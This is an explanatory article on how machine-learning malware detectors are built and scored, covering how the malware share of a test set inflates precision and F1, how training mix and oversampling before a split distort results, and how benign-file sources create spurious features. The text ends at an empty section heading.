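# How Malware Detectors Are Mismeasured: Benign Mix, Data Splits and Tuning on Validation Data

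## How is a malware detector built from file features, and how is it scored?

A malware detector is a program that decides whether a file is malicious. The oldest kind compares each file with signatures, hashes or byte patterns that analysts took from known malware. Signatures work quickly and rarely flag a harmless program, but they miss malware that no analyst has seen yet. Since at least 2001, researchers have also trained detectors with machine learning. They give an algorithm many files already labeled malicious or benign, and the algorithm finds combinations of properties that separate the two groups.

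Many of these detectors rely on static features, which are properties of a program file that software can read without running it. The alternative is to run the file in an isolated environment and record its behaviour, but this takes more time and computing power, and some malware stays dormant when it detects such an environment. Static inspection can also stop a malicious file before it starts. However, a packer (a tool that compresses or encrypts a program's code until launch) hides much of what a static detector would read.

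Published detection rates are often very high, but they often fail to carry over to other files. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for Windows programs on two public collections. On test files from those collections, it caught 97.5% of the malware while wrongly flagging 1% of benign files. On a third collection, at the same false alarm rate, it caught 35.5%. They attribute such drops to differences in the files' origin, age and degree of disguise. Published rates also depend on how researchers mix malicious and benign files, divide them between training and testing, and choose the final model's features and settings.

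### From a program file to a list of numbers

A Windows executable file uses the Portable Executable (PE) format, which begins with headers. These record the type of processor, the version of the linker that assembled the file, the size of the code and the address where execution begins. Sections follow the headers and hold the code, data and resources such as icons and menus. An import table lists the functions that the program uses from shared libraries.

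A learning algorithm needs all this as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) provides code that turns any PE file into such a vector, and a large collection of these vectors. The first version of the vector had 2,351 numbers. The second added the data directories, which are pointers in the header to tables such as imports and certificates, for a total of 2,381. Later Windows collections adopted that format, so a model trained on one can run on another.

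Of the 2,381 numbers, 256 form a byte histogram, which gives the share of the file that each byte value makes up. Another 256 numbers pair byte values with entropy, which measures how evenly the values are spread within a stretch of the file and is high for compressed or encrypted code. The feature extractor computes these using a 2,048-byte window that moves along the file in steps of 1,024 bytes. Other numbers describe the file's printable strings, including how many there are, their average length, how many begin with "C:\" and so might be file paths, and how often a web address appears.

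Names are harder to encode because there is no fixed list of all the functions a program might import. EMBER handles them with the hashing trick. A hash function turns each name, such as "kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA", into a bin number, and the vector records what fell into each bin. Library names get 256 bins, imported functions 1,024 and exported functions 128. Library names and imported functions together take up 1,280 of the vector's 2,381 numbers, more than half. Two unrelated names sometimes share a bin, and the model cannot then tell them apart.

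Android apps instead contain a manifest, which declares what the app needs from the phone, and dex code, the compiled instructions. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, extracted eight sets of text strings from these two parts. Four sets come from the manifest: requested hardware, requested permissions, component names, and the intents (system messages, such as "the phone has just started") that the app listens for. The other four come from the code: calls to functions that Android restricts, the permissions the app actually uses, calls that often appear in malware, and network addresses.

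Drebin represents each app as a vector with one position for each of the roughly 545,000 distinct strings in the whole collection. A position is 1 if the app contains that string and 0 otherwise. The detector is a linear support vector machine. Training gives each string a weight, and the detector adds up the weights of the strings in an app and flags the app if the total passes a threshold. For FakeInstaller, a group of malicious apps that send expensive text messages, the call "sendSMS" had the highest average weight, 1.12. For another group, GoldDream, the name of a single server had the second highest. A heavily weighted string can therefore describe a kind of behaviour or point to one criminal operation.

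An EMBER vector has a fixed length, while a Drebin vector gets longer as more apps are collected. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) applied the Drebin method to 259,230 apps, got more than two million features, and kept the 10,000 that a trained classifier weighted most heavily.

### From collected files to a tested detector

Building a detector starts with collecting files. The first choice is how many malicious and benign files to include, and where to get them. The fraction of files that are malicious is the malware share, also called the base rate. Malicious files are easy to get because sharing sites offer them for free. Most benign programs are under copyright, so the public Windows collections offer benign files only as feature vectors or hashes.

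The files then need labels. Nobody can inspect a million programs by hand, so researchers use the verdicts of antivirus products, usually through VirusTotal, a service that scans each submitted file with about 70 of them. The products disagree, so every project needs a rule for combining their verdicts. Anderson and Roth labelled a file benign if no product flagged it and malicious if more than 40 did. Arp and colleagues used ten scanners, labelled a file malicious if at least two flagged it, and removed adware. Kan and colleagues required at least four detections for malware and none for a benign app, and excluded apps with one to three detections, about 9% of their source.

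A strict labeling rule gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier, because it excludes the files on which antivirus products disagree. Those files are probably also hard for a new detector to classify. Anderson and Roth acknowledged this, calling their collection relatively "easy".

Verdicts also change with time. In *EMBERSim*, Corlătescu, Dinu and colleagues (2023) queried VirusTotal again for the files of the 2018 EMBER collection. Of the 400,000 labelled benign, 21,208 now had malware tags derived from antivirus reports, which the researchers attribute to adware and similar borderline programs. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) allowed for such changes by taking labels from scans made at least 30 days after a file first appeared. They labelled a file malware only if five products with no known business ties to one another detected it. They found 6,315 files that met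 this rule but that no product had flagged at first, so first-day labels would have counted them as benign.

The second choice is how to split the files into training, validation and test sets. The researcher fits the model on the training set, compares versions of it on the validation set, and measures the chosen version once on the test set. A random split assigns files to these sets by chance, regardless of their date, origin or malware family (a group of malicious programs derived from one code base). Arp and colleagues split their apps randomly, training on two thirds and testing on the rest, and averaged the results over ten repetitions. In a temporal split, every training file is older than every test file. This is closer to how detectors are used and usually gives lower scores.

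Cross-validation splits the files several times instead of once. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the files into k equal parts, trains on all parts but one, tests on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been used for testing. With 20,000 files and k = 10, ten models are each trained on 18,000 files and tested on the remaining 2,000, and the result is the average of the ten scores. Because every file is used for testing exactly once, this gives a steadier estimate when the collection is small. Researchers use cross-validation both to compare settings within the training set and to produce the final published score. They normally assign files to the parts at random, so cross-validation shares any faults of a random split.

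The third choice covers everything the researcher adjusts to improve the model, including which features to keep, the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree) and the decision threshold. Vieira and colleagues cut the EMBER vector to 384 numbers or fewer, searched automatically for hyperparameters, and compared the results on validation files. They also rescaled every feature to a common range, and computed the scaling from the training files alone. Using all the files would have caused leakage, which means the model would have benefited from information about the test set that it would not have in real use. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (Loi, Borile and Ucci, 2021) also kept the EMBER test files out of development, using the 600,000 labelled training files for all training and validation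 and saving the test files for the final assessment.

Most detectors output a score, so the last step is to choose a threshold above which a file counts as malicious. Anderson and Roth's baseline was a set of 100 gradient-boosted decision trees, which are small trees built in sequence so that each corrects errors left by the earlier ones. It gave each file a score between 0 and 1. In *BODMAS*, Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues (2021) chose the threshold that would flag 0.1% of the benign validation files, then applied it unchanged to a year of newer files.

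### The measures

Suppose we test a detector on 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files. The table below, called a confusion matrix, shows its decisions.

| | Flagged as malicious | Passed as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 malicious files | 9,800 | 200 |
| 10,000 benign files | 100 | 9,900 |

If a detector is tested on 10,000 malicious and 10,000 benign files, it might flag 9,800 of the malicious files and 100 of the benign ones. Its recall, or true positive rate, is the fraction of malicious files it flags, which is 98%. Its false positive rate is the fraction of benign files it wrongly flags, which is 1%. Its accuracy is the fraction of all files it classifies correctly, which is 19,700 of 20,000, or 98.5%.

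Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 9,800 of 9,900, or 99.0%. Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one class, but precision depends on both, so it falls when malicious files make up a smaller share of the files tested. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum, here 98.5%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. For example, a detector with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average would be 55%.

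All these values are for a single threshold. A lower threshold catches more malware but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. Anderson and Roth's baseline caught more than 98.2% of the malware in its test set at a false positive rate below 1%, close to the example above. At a threshold of 0.871, where the false positive rate was below 0.1%, it caught about 93%. Lowering the false positive limit from 1% to 0.1% therefore let through roughly 5,000 more of the 100,000 malicious test files.

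The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A confusion matrix gives only one point on the curve, so it doesn't determine the AUC. If straight lines connect the example's point to the lower-left and upper-right corners of the plot, the area under them is 0.985, but curves through that point can have any area from 0.970 to 0.9998.

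For a detector that must rarely raise false alarms, recall at a stated false positive rate, commonly 1% or 0.1%, is more informative than the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC also covers thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag a third of all benign files. Anderson and Roth's baseline had an AUC above 0.999 but still missed 7% of malware at a 0.1% false positive rate. Yang and colleagues left out AUC for this reason and reported F1 and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold.

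Measuring a low false positive rate reliably takes a large test set. In the example, a rate of 0.1% would mean ten false positives, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) considered even EMBER's 200,000 test files too few for rates of 1 in 1,000 or below, and found in their own work that they needed three to four million test files to rank models stably.

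### The public collections

Most of the experiments that researchers can repeat draw on a handful of public collections. The malware shares below count labelled files only.

| Collection | Files | Dates | Malware share | Split supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER 2017 (Windows) | 1.1 million, 300,000 of them unlabelled | 2017 or earlier | 50% | Temporal: November and December 2017 for testing |
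| EMBER 2018 (Windows) | 1 million, 200,000 of them unlabelled | 95% from 2018, the rest earlier | 50% | Temporal: 600,000 labelled files for training, 200,000 for testing |
| SOREL-20M (Windows) | 19.4 million | January 2017 to April 2019 | 51% | Temporal, with a validation set |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 134,435 | Malware August 2019 to September 2020; benign files from 2007 on | 43% | None; files carry dates |
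| EMBER2024 (Windows, Android, Linux, PDF) | 3.2 million | September 2023 to December 2024 | 50% | Temporal: 52 weeks for training, 12 for testing, plus the 6,315 initially undetected files |
| AndroZoo (Android) | 27.4 million | Collected since 2013, still growing | About 16% in 2023 | None |

Three of the rows show 50% by design. Joyce and colleagues, for example, drew 25,250 malicious and 25,250 benign files for every week. SOREL-20M also looks balanced overall, but malware makes up 60% of its training set, 39% of its validation set and 32% of its test set.

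The two older EMBER collections differ in how their files were selected, as well as in year. Phil Roth explained in a conference talk, *EMBER Improvements* (2019), that a new selection process for the 2018 files was meant to make the test set harder to classify, and that it also removed the worst outliers and some duplicates. The benchmark model's AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.996. Elastic, which absorbed EMBER's original publisher, Endgame, warns about this inconsistency on the project's page, because a drop in performance when the two years are combined may reflect the change in selection.

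A file's age alone partly predicts its label in both EMBER 2018, where the older files are mostly benign, and BODMAS, which has benign files from twelve years before its first malware. On Android, the recorded date may be wrong. Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues (2024), in *AndroZoo*, counted 8.7 million app files whose internal timestamp reads 1980, decades before Android existed, and have since added upload dates from Google Play. They also report that the 23.9 million files then in the collection came from only 8.7 million apps, an average of 2.74 versions each. AndroZoo provides antivirus results, but each user decides which apps to select, how to label them and how to split them, so two studies that cite it may have tested on very different sets of apps.

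## What does a half-malicious dataset do to the reported figures?

The malware share of a dataset affects published results through both the test set and the training set. In the test set, it determines how many benign files the detector could wrongly flag, and so affects how many of its alarms are false. In the training set, it influences the boundary the model learns between malicious and benign files. Researchers can set the two shares separately, and have good reason to, because a share that helps in training can make a test misleading.

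### Precision and the malware share

The detector in the earlier example flagged 98% of malicious files and 1% of benign ones, in a test with equal numbers of each. Its users will probably meet a different mix. Let s be the malware share of the files they meet, TPR the recall (true positive rate) and FPR the false positive rate. Out of N files, sN are malicious, and the detector flags TPR × sN of them. The other (1 − s)N are benign, and it flags FPR × (1 − s)N of those. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

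precision = s·TPR / (s·TPR + (1 − s)·FPR)

The table applies this to 100,000 files at four malware shares.

| Malware share | Malicious files flagged | Benign files flagged | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,000 | 500 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| 10% | 9,800 | 900 | 91.6% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| 1% | 980 | 990 | 49.7% | 66.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 999 | 8.9% | 16.4% | 99.0% |

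The detector is the same in every row. When 1% of files are malicious, half of its alarms are false, and at 0.1% more than nine in ten are. Yet accuracy rises slightly, because it is an average over all files and nearly all of them are now benign. In the last row, a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99.9%, which is higher than the detector's.

The same relation is easier to calculate mentally using odds. The odds that a flagged file is malicious equal the odds among all files multiplied by the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR, which is 98 here. If half the files are malicious, the odds start at 1:1 and rise to 98:1 after an alarm. If 1% are malicious, they start at 1:99 and rise to about 1:1. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) applies this method to features taken from computer memory. One feature, a flag for network connections, appears in 55.2% of the malware records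 and 3.1% of the benign ones, a likelihood ratio of 17.8. An alarm based on that flag alone would be right 95% of the time in a half-malicious sample, but only 15% of the time at a malware share of 1%.

Security researchers have known about this problem for a quarter of a century as the base-rate fallacy, which means judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) introduces it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being sick.

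Axelsson then imagined a small computer network that logs a million records a day, with two attempted intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Grouped in tens, the records make 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. If a detector catches both and wrongly flags one benign event in 1,000, the security officer gets about 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, so about 2% of the alarms are genuine. For two thirds of the alarms to be genuine, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Based on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, Axelsson thought it likely that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its signals are false.

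Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system far more than its detection rate does, and the running example shows the same effect. At a malware share of 1%, raising recall from 98% to 100% increases precision only from 49.7% to 50.3%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% instead, with recall still at 98%, increases precision to 90.8%.

Recent papers still leave this conversion to the reader. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) presents MalwareFormer, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Its test set held 17,211 malicious and 13,022 benign files, a malware share of 57%, which the paper includes among "realistic class distributions". MalwareFormer caught 16,966 of the malicious files and raised 253 false alarms, so its precision was 98.5%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would be 85% at a malware share of 10% and 34% at a share of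 1%. Readers can calculate this because the paper reports the numbers of true and false positives and negatives; accuracy or F1 alone would not be enough.

A balanced test can also mislead about which of two detectors is better. Suppose detector A catches 99.9% of malware and flags 2% of benign files, while detector B catches 95% and flags 0.1%. On a half-malicious test set, A has the higher accuracy, 98.95% against 97.45%. At a malware share of 1%, two thirds of A's alarms are false, compared with about a tenth of B's. Choosing between them requires recall and the false positive rate separately, but accuracy merges the two into one number. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) takes the opposite view, that recall and the area under the ROC curve add little when the classes are equal in size. Equal classes do stop accuracy from rewarding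 a detector that always gives the same answer, but a missed malicious file and a false alarm still aren't equally harmful to the user.

F1 is also inflated when malware is in the majority. A program that flags every file has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the malware share, so its F1 is 0.18 on a test set with 10% malware, 0.67 on a balanced one and 0.95 on one with 90% malware. An F1 of 0.95 therefore cannot be judged without knowing the mix. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (2026), a replication on a dataset with 97% malware, treats benign files as the positive class, as the original study did, so its precision and recall measure how well the model recognises benign files. This avoids the inflated baseline, since flagging every file would otherwise have given an F1 of 0.985. However, its F1 cannot be compared with those of papers that count malware as the positive class.

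### An experiment that varied only the test mix

Kan and colleagues measured the effect on Android detectors. They drew 259,230 apps from AndroZoo, dated from January 2014 to December 2018. About 10% of the apps (26,387) were malicious, and the monthly share stayed between 8% and 12%. They trained two detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on apps from the following four years. The detectors were Drebin and DeepDrebin, a neural network that takes the same features as input.

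The researchers raised the malware share of the test set by removing benign apps at random and keeping every malicious one. Adding malware until it made up 90% of the set would have needed too much computing and storage. Recall could not change, because the model and the malicious test apps stayed the same. Removing benign apps reduced the number of false positives, which raised precision and therefore F1. The researchers ran this comparison for models trained on 10% malware and for models trained on 90%.

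| Detector | Malware in training set | F1 with 10% malware in test set | F1 with 90% malware in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Drebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| DeepDrebin | 10% | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| DeepDrebin | 90% | 0.39 | 0.84 |

For the models trained on 90% malware, F1 at least doubled although the detectors had not improved. Applying the precision formula to Drebin's two scores, 0.39 and 0.80, shows that a recall of about 68% and a false positive rate of about 20% produce both. A detector that wrongly flags one benign app in five is of no practical use, yet it reaches an F1 of 0.80 when benign apps are scarce. Flagging every app would have scored higher, at 0.95.

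The models trained on 10% malware gained much less because they missed most of the malware, and low recall limits F1 however high the precision. For Drebin, this reverses the ranking. When 10% of the test set is malware, the model trained on 10% malware has the higher F1, at 0.47 against 0.39. When 90% is malware, the model trained on 90% has the higher F1, at 0.80 against 0.53.

The first version of *TESSERACT*, published in 2019 by Pendlebury, Pierazzi and others, traced a published score to the same cause. MaMaDroid, an Android detector that models the order in which an app calls system functions, had a reported F1 of up to 0.99 on a dataset that was 86% malware. In cross-validation on 129,728 newer apps, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 when 90% of the apps in training and testing were malicious and 0.83 when 10% were. Drebin scored 0.98 and 0.91. On published scores alone, MaMaDroid would have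 looked like the best of the three detectors in the study. The drop to 0.83 combines the effects of changing the malware share in the training set and in the test set, since both changed together.

### Which share is realistic?

Kan and colleagues conclude from this result that the malware share of the test set should be as close as possible to the share the detector will meet in use. Researchers can choose the share in the training set, but if they move the test share away from the real one, they are no longer measuring performance in use. Their software has functions for enforcing this rule, which Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) describe in *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security*. One removes files from the larger class until a set has the desired mix, and another checks whether each test period stays within a given margin of that mix.

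Nobody knows precisely what share of apps in the field are malicious. For Android, Kan and colleagues cite about 6% from a security company's own data, about 8% from a study of app markets, 6% to 10% from Google's security report for 2017, and 16.3% from AndroZoo in 2023. The 2019 version of their paper found 18.8% in AndroZoo. They settled on 10% as a rough average and warned against treating it as a standard. The estimates also come from different populations, and apps collected for research may not resemble those on people's phones. For the detector in the running example, precision would be 86% if 6% of apps were malicious and 95% if 16% were.

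Outside Android, malware can even be the majority. It is a small minority of network traffic but, in one study that Kan and colleagues cite, it made up most of users' downloads of program files. Kan and colleagues found no reliable estimate for Windows programs or PDF documents, so they kept the malware shares of existing datasets, which were 37% for the EMBER files they used and about 7% for a PDF collection. They argue that EMBER's size and varied sources make its mix credible. That argument is weak because Anderson and Roth decided how many malicious and benign files to include, and collecting more files in the same proportions would not make those proportions more realistic.

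When the share of malware is uncertain, a single precision figure is misleadingly exact. Recall, the false positive rate and precision at several plausible shares let readers work out the precision for their own setting. The plausible shares depend on where the detector is used. An email gateway, an app store's review queue and a scanner that checks every program on an office computer handle very different mixes of malicious and benign files, even if all three run the same model.

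### How the training mix moves the boundary

A learning algorithm designed to minimise errors on its training files will favour the larger class where the two classes overlap. Suppose a certain combination of features occurs in 30 of every 1,000 malicious files and 10 of every 1,000 benign ones. In a training set with 1,000 files of each class, 30 malicious and 10 benign files have that combination, so the algorithm makes fewer errors by calling them all malicious. In a training set with 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign files, the counts are 30 and 90, so it makes fewer errors by calling them all benign.

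Adding malware to the training set therefore moves the decision boundary into a region where benign files are common. The model catches more malware, so recall rises, but it also flags more benign files, so precision falls. Kan and colleagues showed this for Drebin by training on different mixes of malicious and benign apps from 2014 while keeping the test set at 10% malware.

| Malware in training set | False positives | Malicious apps missed | Precision | Recall | F1 |
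|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,616 | 15,637 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 10% | 3,201 | 13,251 | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 55% | 12,053 | 10,409 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 95% | 48,891 | 5,878 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The counts cover all four test years. The last three columns are monthly averages, which is why the F1 for 10% is 0.50 here and 0.47 in the previous table. Between the second row and the last, the detector misses less than half as many malicious apps but raises 15 times as many false alarms. The trade-off was more extreme for DeepDrebin trained on 95% malware, which missed only 1,844 malicious apps but wrongly flagged 86,487 benign ones.

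To minimize total errors, a detector should be trained on the mix of malicious and benign software expected in use. But a missed infection may do far more harm than a false alarm, so minimizing total errors is often the wrong aim in security. Training on a larger share of malware is one way to give priority to catching infections.

### Correcting scores for a changed share

Part of the effect of the training mix can be undone after training. Many detectors output a score that estimates the probability that a file is malicious. Call the score p and the malware share of the training set t. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the file is malicious are the odds before looking at it multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

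p / (1 − p) = [t / (1 − t)] × likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio compares how often files with these features occur among malicious files and among benign ones. It does not depend on how many files of each class there are. If the share in use is s, only the first factor on the right changes, so the corrected score p′ satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = [p / (1 − p)] × [s / (1 − s)] / [t / (1 − t)]

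A score of 0.90 from a model trained on a half-malicious set has odds of 9 to 1, and the training odds t/(1 − t) are 1. If 1% of files in use are malicious, s/(1 − s) is 1/99. The corrected odds are then 9/99, or about 0.091, and the file's probability of being malicious is 0.091/1.091, or about 0.083, rather than 0.90. If 10% of files in use are malicious, the same score is corrected to 0.50. At 1%, a file would need an original score of 0.99 to reach a corrected probability of 0.50.

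*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for a training set balanced by discarding benign files. It needs only the fraction of benign files kept. Going from 1% malware to 50% means keeping one benign file in 99, and the formula again turns 0.90 into 0.083. The paper cautions that the correction is exact only if the model's original probabilities were exact for the training mix, and that any error in them carries over.

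The effective share of malware in a training set can also differ from its share of the files. Many algorithms accept class weights, which make an error on one class count more than an error on the other. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that these weights then determine the share built into the scores. It also describes systems that identify speakers by voice, whose developers often don't know the share of each class in advance. A common practice there is to train the system to output the likelihood ratio and let whoever uses it supply the share.

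Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, tested how much the correction matters. They trained decision trees on 26 datasets, none of them about malware, and balanced the training sets but left the test sets in their natural proportions. A tree sorts training examples into groups called leaves and normally gives each leaf its majority label. If the natural ratio of rare to common examples is 1 to 5 and the training ratio is 1 to 1, the corrected rule gives a leaf the rare label only if it holds more than five times as many rare examples as common ones. The correction reduced the error rate by 10.6% in relative terms and raised it on only one dataset. They note that several earlier studies of training mixes omitted the correction, which will have affected those studies' results.

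The correction keeps files in the same order, since a higher original score always gives a higher corrected one. It therefore doesn't change the ROC curve, and moving the decision threshold instead gives the same classifications. Retraining on another mix can do more, because it can change the boundary's shape as well as its position. Weiss and Provost also compared training mixes using the same number of training examples. The natural mix generally did well when they counted errors, and a balanced mix did well when they measured the area under the ROC curve. So a half-malicious training set can be a sensible choice even if malware will be rare in use, as long as someone adjusts the scores or the threshold afterwards.

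The errors that rebalancing a training set causes in a model's scores are visible only if someone checks the scores as probabilities. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) did this for two kinds of tree-based model on five general datasets, measuring the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Discarding examples of the larger class until the two classes were equal widened the gap from 0.052 to 0.186. It also raised F1 from 0.530 to 0.555, so a researcher watching only F1 would have seen an improvement. On the most unbalanced dataset, with 70 common examples for each rare one, the gap grew from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu traced most of that increase to a separate problem, which was that the deletion had left only about 50 training examples.

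### Tuning the training share

The training share can be treated as a setting to tune, like any hyperparameter. Kan and colleagues give an algorithm for this, adapted from one by Weiss and Provost. The user picks a target for the malware class (F1, precision or recall) and a maximum tolerated error. The algorithm then works only with the training files:

1. Set aside the most recent training files for validation, with a malware share equal to the estimated field share, and divide them into time slots such as months.
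2. Train a model on the remaining files at the field share, and record its average score on the target across the slots.
3. Remove benign files from the remaining training files until malware makes up a small share of them, such as 5%. Retrain and measure the target and the error on the validation files.
4. Repeat with the share raised in equal steps up to nearly 100%.
5. Keep the share with the best score among those whose error stays within the limit, and train the final model on the whole training set at that share.

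The algorithm limits a different error for each target metric. For recall, it limits the false positive rate, because a model can reach perfect recall by flagging everything. For precision, it limits the fraction of malware missed, and for F1, the fraction of all files that the model gets wrong. When benign files must be removed, the algorithm gives priority to keeping those near the boundary, because they are the most useful for placing it. The 2019 version searched only between the field share and 50%. The later version drops that restriction because the error limit already rules out extreme mixes that make the model flag too many files.

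With F1 as the target, an error limit of 10% and the last four months of 2014 for validation, the algorithm set the malware share at 55% for Drebin and 20% for DeepDrebin. Over four years of testing, F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.51 for Drebin and from 0.49 to 0.53 for DeepDrebin. Over the first two years, it rose from 0.61 to 0.64 for Drebin and from 0.64 to 0.68 for DeepDrebin. These gains were modest, and Drebin's false positives nearly quadrupled over the four years, from 3,201 to 12,053, while its total errors grew from 16,452 to 22,462. F1 obscured this increase because it ignores the benign apps that a detector correctly lets through.

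With precision as the target, the algorithm chose 5% for Drebin, and precision fell from 0.75 to 0.72 over the four years, although it rose from 0.85 to 0.87 over the first two. The best share also depended on the training data. For models trained on apps from 2015 or from 2016, the algorithm chose 35% for both detectors. Gains on other file types were similarly small. Increasing the training share from 25% to 50% raised F1 from 0.80 to 0.83 on Windows files from EMBER, and increasing it from 4% to 10% raised F1 from 0.97 to 0.98 on PDF files.

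### Why oversampling must follow the split

Discarding benign files wastes data, so many researchers balance a dataset by adding to the smaller class. The simplest method, random oversampling, copies existing files. If researchers do this before splitting the data into training and test sets, copies of the same file can end up in both.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign files, and a researcher includes each malicious file nine times to make the classes equal. A random split then puts 80% of the entries into the training set. Each malicious entry in the test set has eight identical copies, and the chance that all eight are also in the test set is 0.2 to the eighth power, or about 3 in a million, so almost every malicious test file has an exact copy in the training set. A model can detect these files by memorising them, so its recall is almost no guide to how well it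 detects malware it has not seen. The benign files are not duplicated, so the researcher would not notice the problem from the false positive rate.

Oversampling before splitting also raises the test set's malware share to 50%, which inflates precision as described above. It makes the test set look larger than it is, too, because 1,800 malicious entries drawn from at most 1,000 different files carry less information than 1,800 different files would.

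SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates artificial examples instead of copies. It picks an example of the smaller class, finds similar ones, and places a new point on the line between it and one of them. Running SMOTE before the split can add a point to the training set that lies between a test file and its neighbour, so the model learns about the region around the test file. This leak is less direct than an exact copy, but both come from resampling before the split.

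The remedy is to split first and then change only the training files. In cross-validation, this means resampling within each round, after setting aside the test files. Liu followed this order in every comparison. Liu also found that the odds correction fails after SMOTE. The correction assumes that only the class proportions have changed, but SMOTE also changes what the smaller class looks like. The remedy there is to fit a new mapping from scores to probabilities on separate files, which cut the average gap from 0.061 to 0.021. Class weights avoid the copying problem because they leave the files unchanged.

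### What a balanced test measures well

A half-malicious test set can still give useful figures. Recall is computed only from the malware and the false positive rate only from the benign software, and the ROC curve plots one against the other. Recall at a fixed false positive rate and ROC area therefore don't depend on the share of malware, apart from sampling error.

For such measures, a balanced set often works better. A set of 100,000 files with a malware share of 0.1% would contain 100 malicious files, and each missed file would lower recall by a full percentage point. Kan and colleagues chose 10% for a similar reason, since a lower share would have left too few malicious apps in each month. A researcher can measure the two rates on a balanced set and then calculate precision for any malware share.

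Because ROC area does not depend on the malware share, it can look excellent even when most of a detector's alarms are false. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) show this with an artificial detector that faces 100 benign files for every malicious one. Its ROC curve looks excellent and includes a point with 99% recall at a 1% false positive rate, but at that point the detector raises 100 false alarms for every 99 correct ones. They recommend a precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold, and advise limiting ROC curves to false positive rates that users could tolerate.

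Precision-recall curves depend on the malware share, which makes them hard to compare between test sets. The area under the curve for a detector that guesses at random equals the malware share, so it is 0.5 on a balanced set and 0.01 on a set with 1% malware. Joyce and colleagues tested models on the EMBER2024 malware that antivirus products had initially missed, combined with the ordinary benign test files. The PDF set, for example, had 805 malicious files and 6,000 benign ones. They considered ROC area misleading on such unequal classes and relied on precision-recall area, by which the models performed poorly. On the main, balanced test set, the two areas had been almost identical, at 0.9969 and 0.9971. But the initially missed malware was both harder to detect and a smaller share of the files, and the smaller share alone would have lowered the precision-recall area somewhat.

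Arp, Quiring and colleagues warn that precision is also misleading when a test set contains too much malware. In that case they suggest the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the detector's decisions match the labels. It uses all four cells of the confusion matrix, but it still varies with the malware share, because any measure of how trustworthy an alarm is depends on how common malware is. For the detector with 98% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the coefficient is 0.97 on a balanced set and 0.69 when malware makes up 1% of the set.

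Converting results from a balanced test to another share of malware also requires that the malicious and benign files in use be of the same kinds as those in the test. Kan and colleagues guaranteed this in their experiment by removing benign apps at random. Moving a detector from a research collection to a company's computers changes the kinds of programs it scans as well as the share that are malicious, so recall and the false positive rate change too. The formula then gives the precision for the test's kinds of files at the company's share of malware, not for the files on its computers.

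Matching the share of malware found in the field does not solve this either. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that followed the rules on malware share and on the order of training and test dates. One, Transcendent, matches the collection of Kan and colleagues in size, period and labelling threshold. The other, APIGraph, covers the same years after trimming. All five detectors tested had consistently higher F1 on APIGraph. APIGraph required 15 antivirus detections to label an app as malware, while Transcendent required four, so APIGraph's malware was probably more obvious. The two datasets also drew their dates and apps from different sources.

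## Does it matter where the benign files come from?

A dataset can have a realistic share of malware and still give misleading results if its malicious and benign files came from different sources. Files from one source tend to share properties unrelated to malice, such as a company name, a compiler version or the address of an app store. If one company made nearly all the benign files, its name separates the classes almost perfectly, and a learning algorithm will use it. Researchers call such a property a spurious feature.

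Suppose a researcher takes all the malware from a sharing site and all the benign files from a fresh installation of Windows. The text "Microsoft Corporation" appears in 95% of the benign files and 2% of the malicious ones. A detector that flags every file without that text has a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 5%. On an office computer where only 20% of the benign programs contain the text, the same detector wrongly flags the other 80%. The researcher can't discover this by testing on files from the original two sources, because the text separates them as well as it separates the training files. Correcting for the malware share doesn't help either, because the measured false positive rate is wrong for the office computer.

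### Microsoft's files and everyone else's

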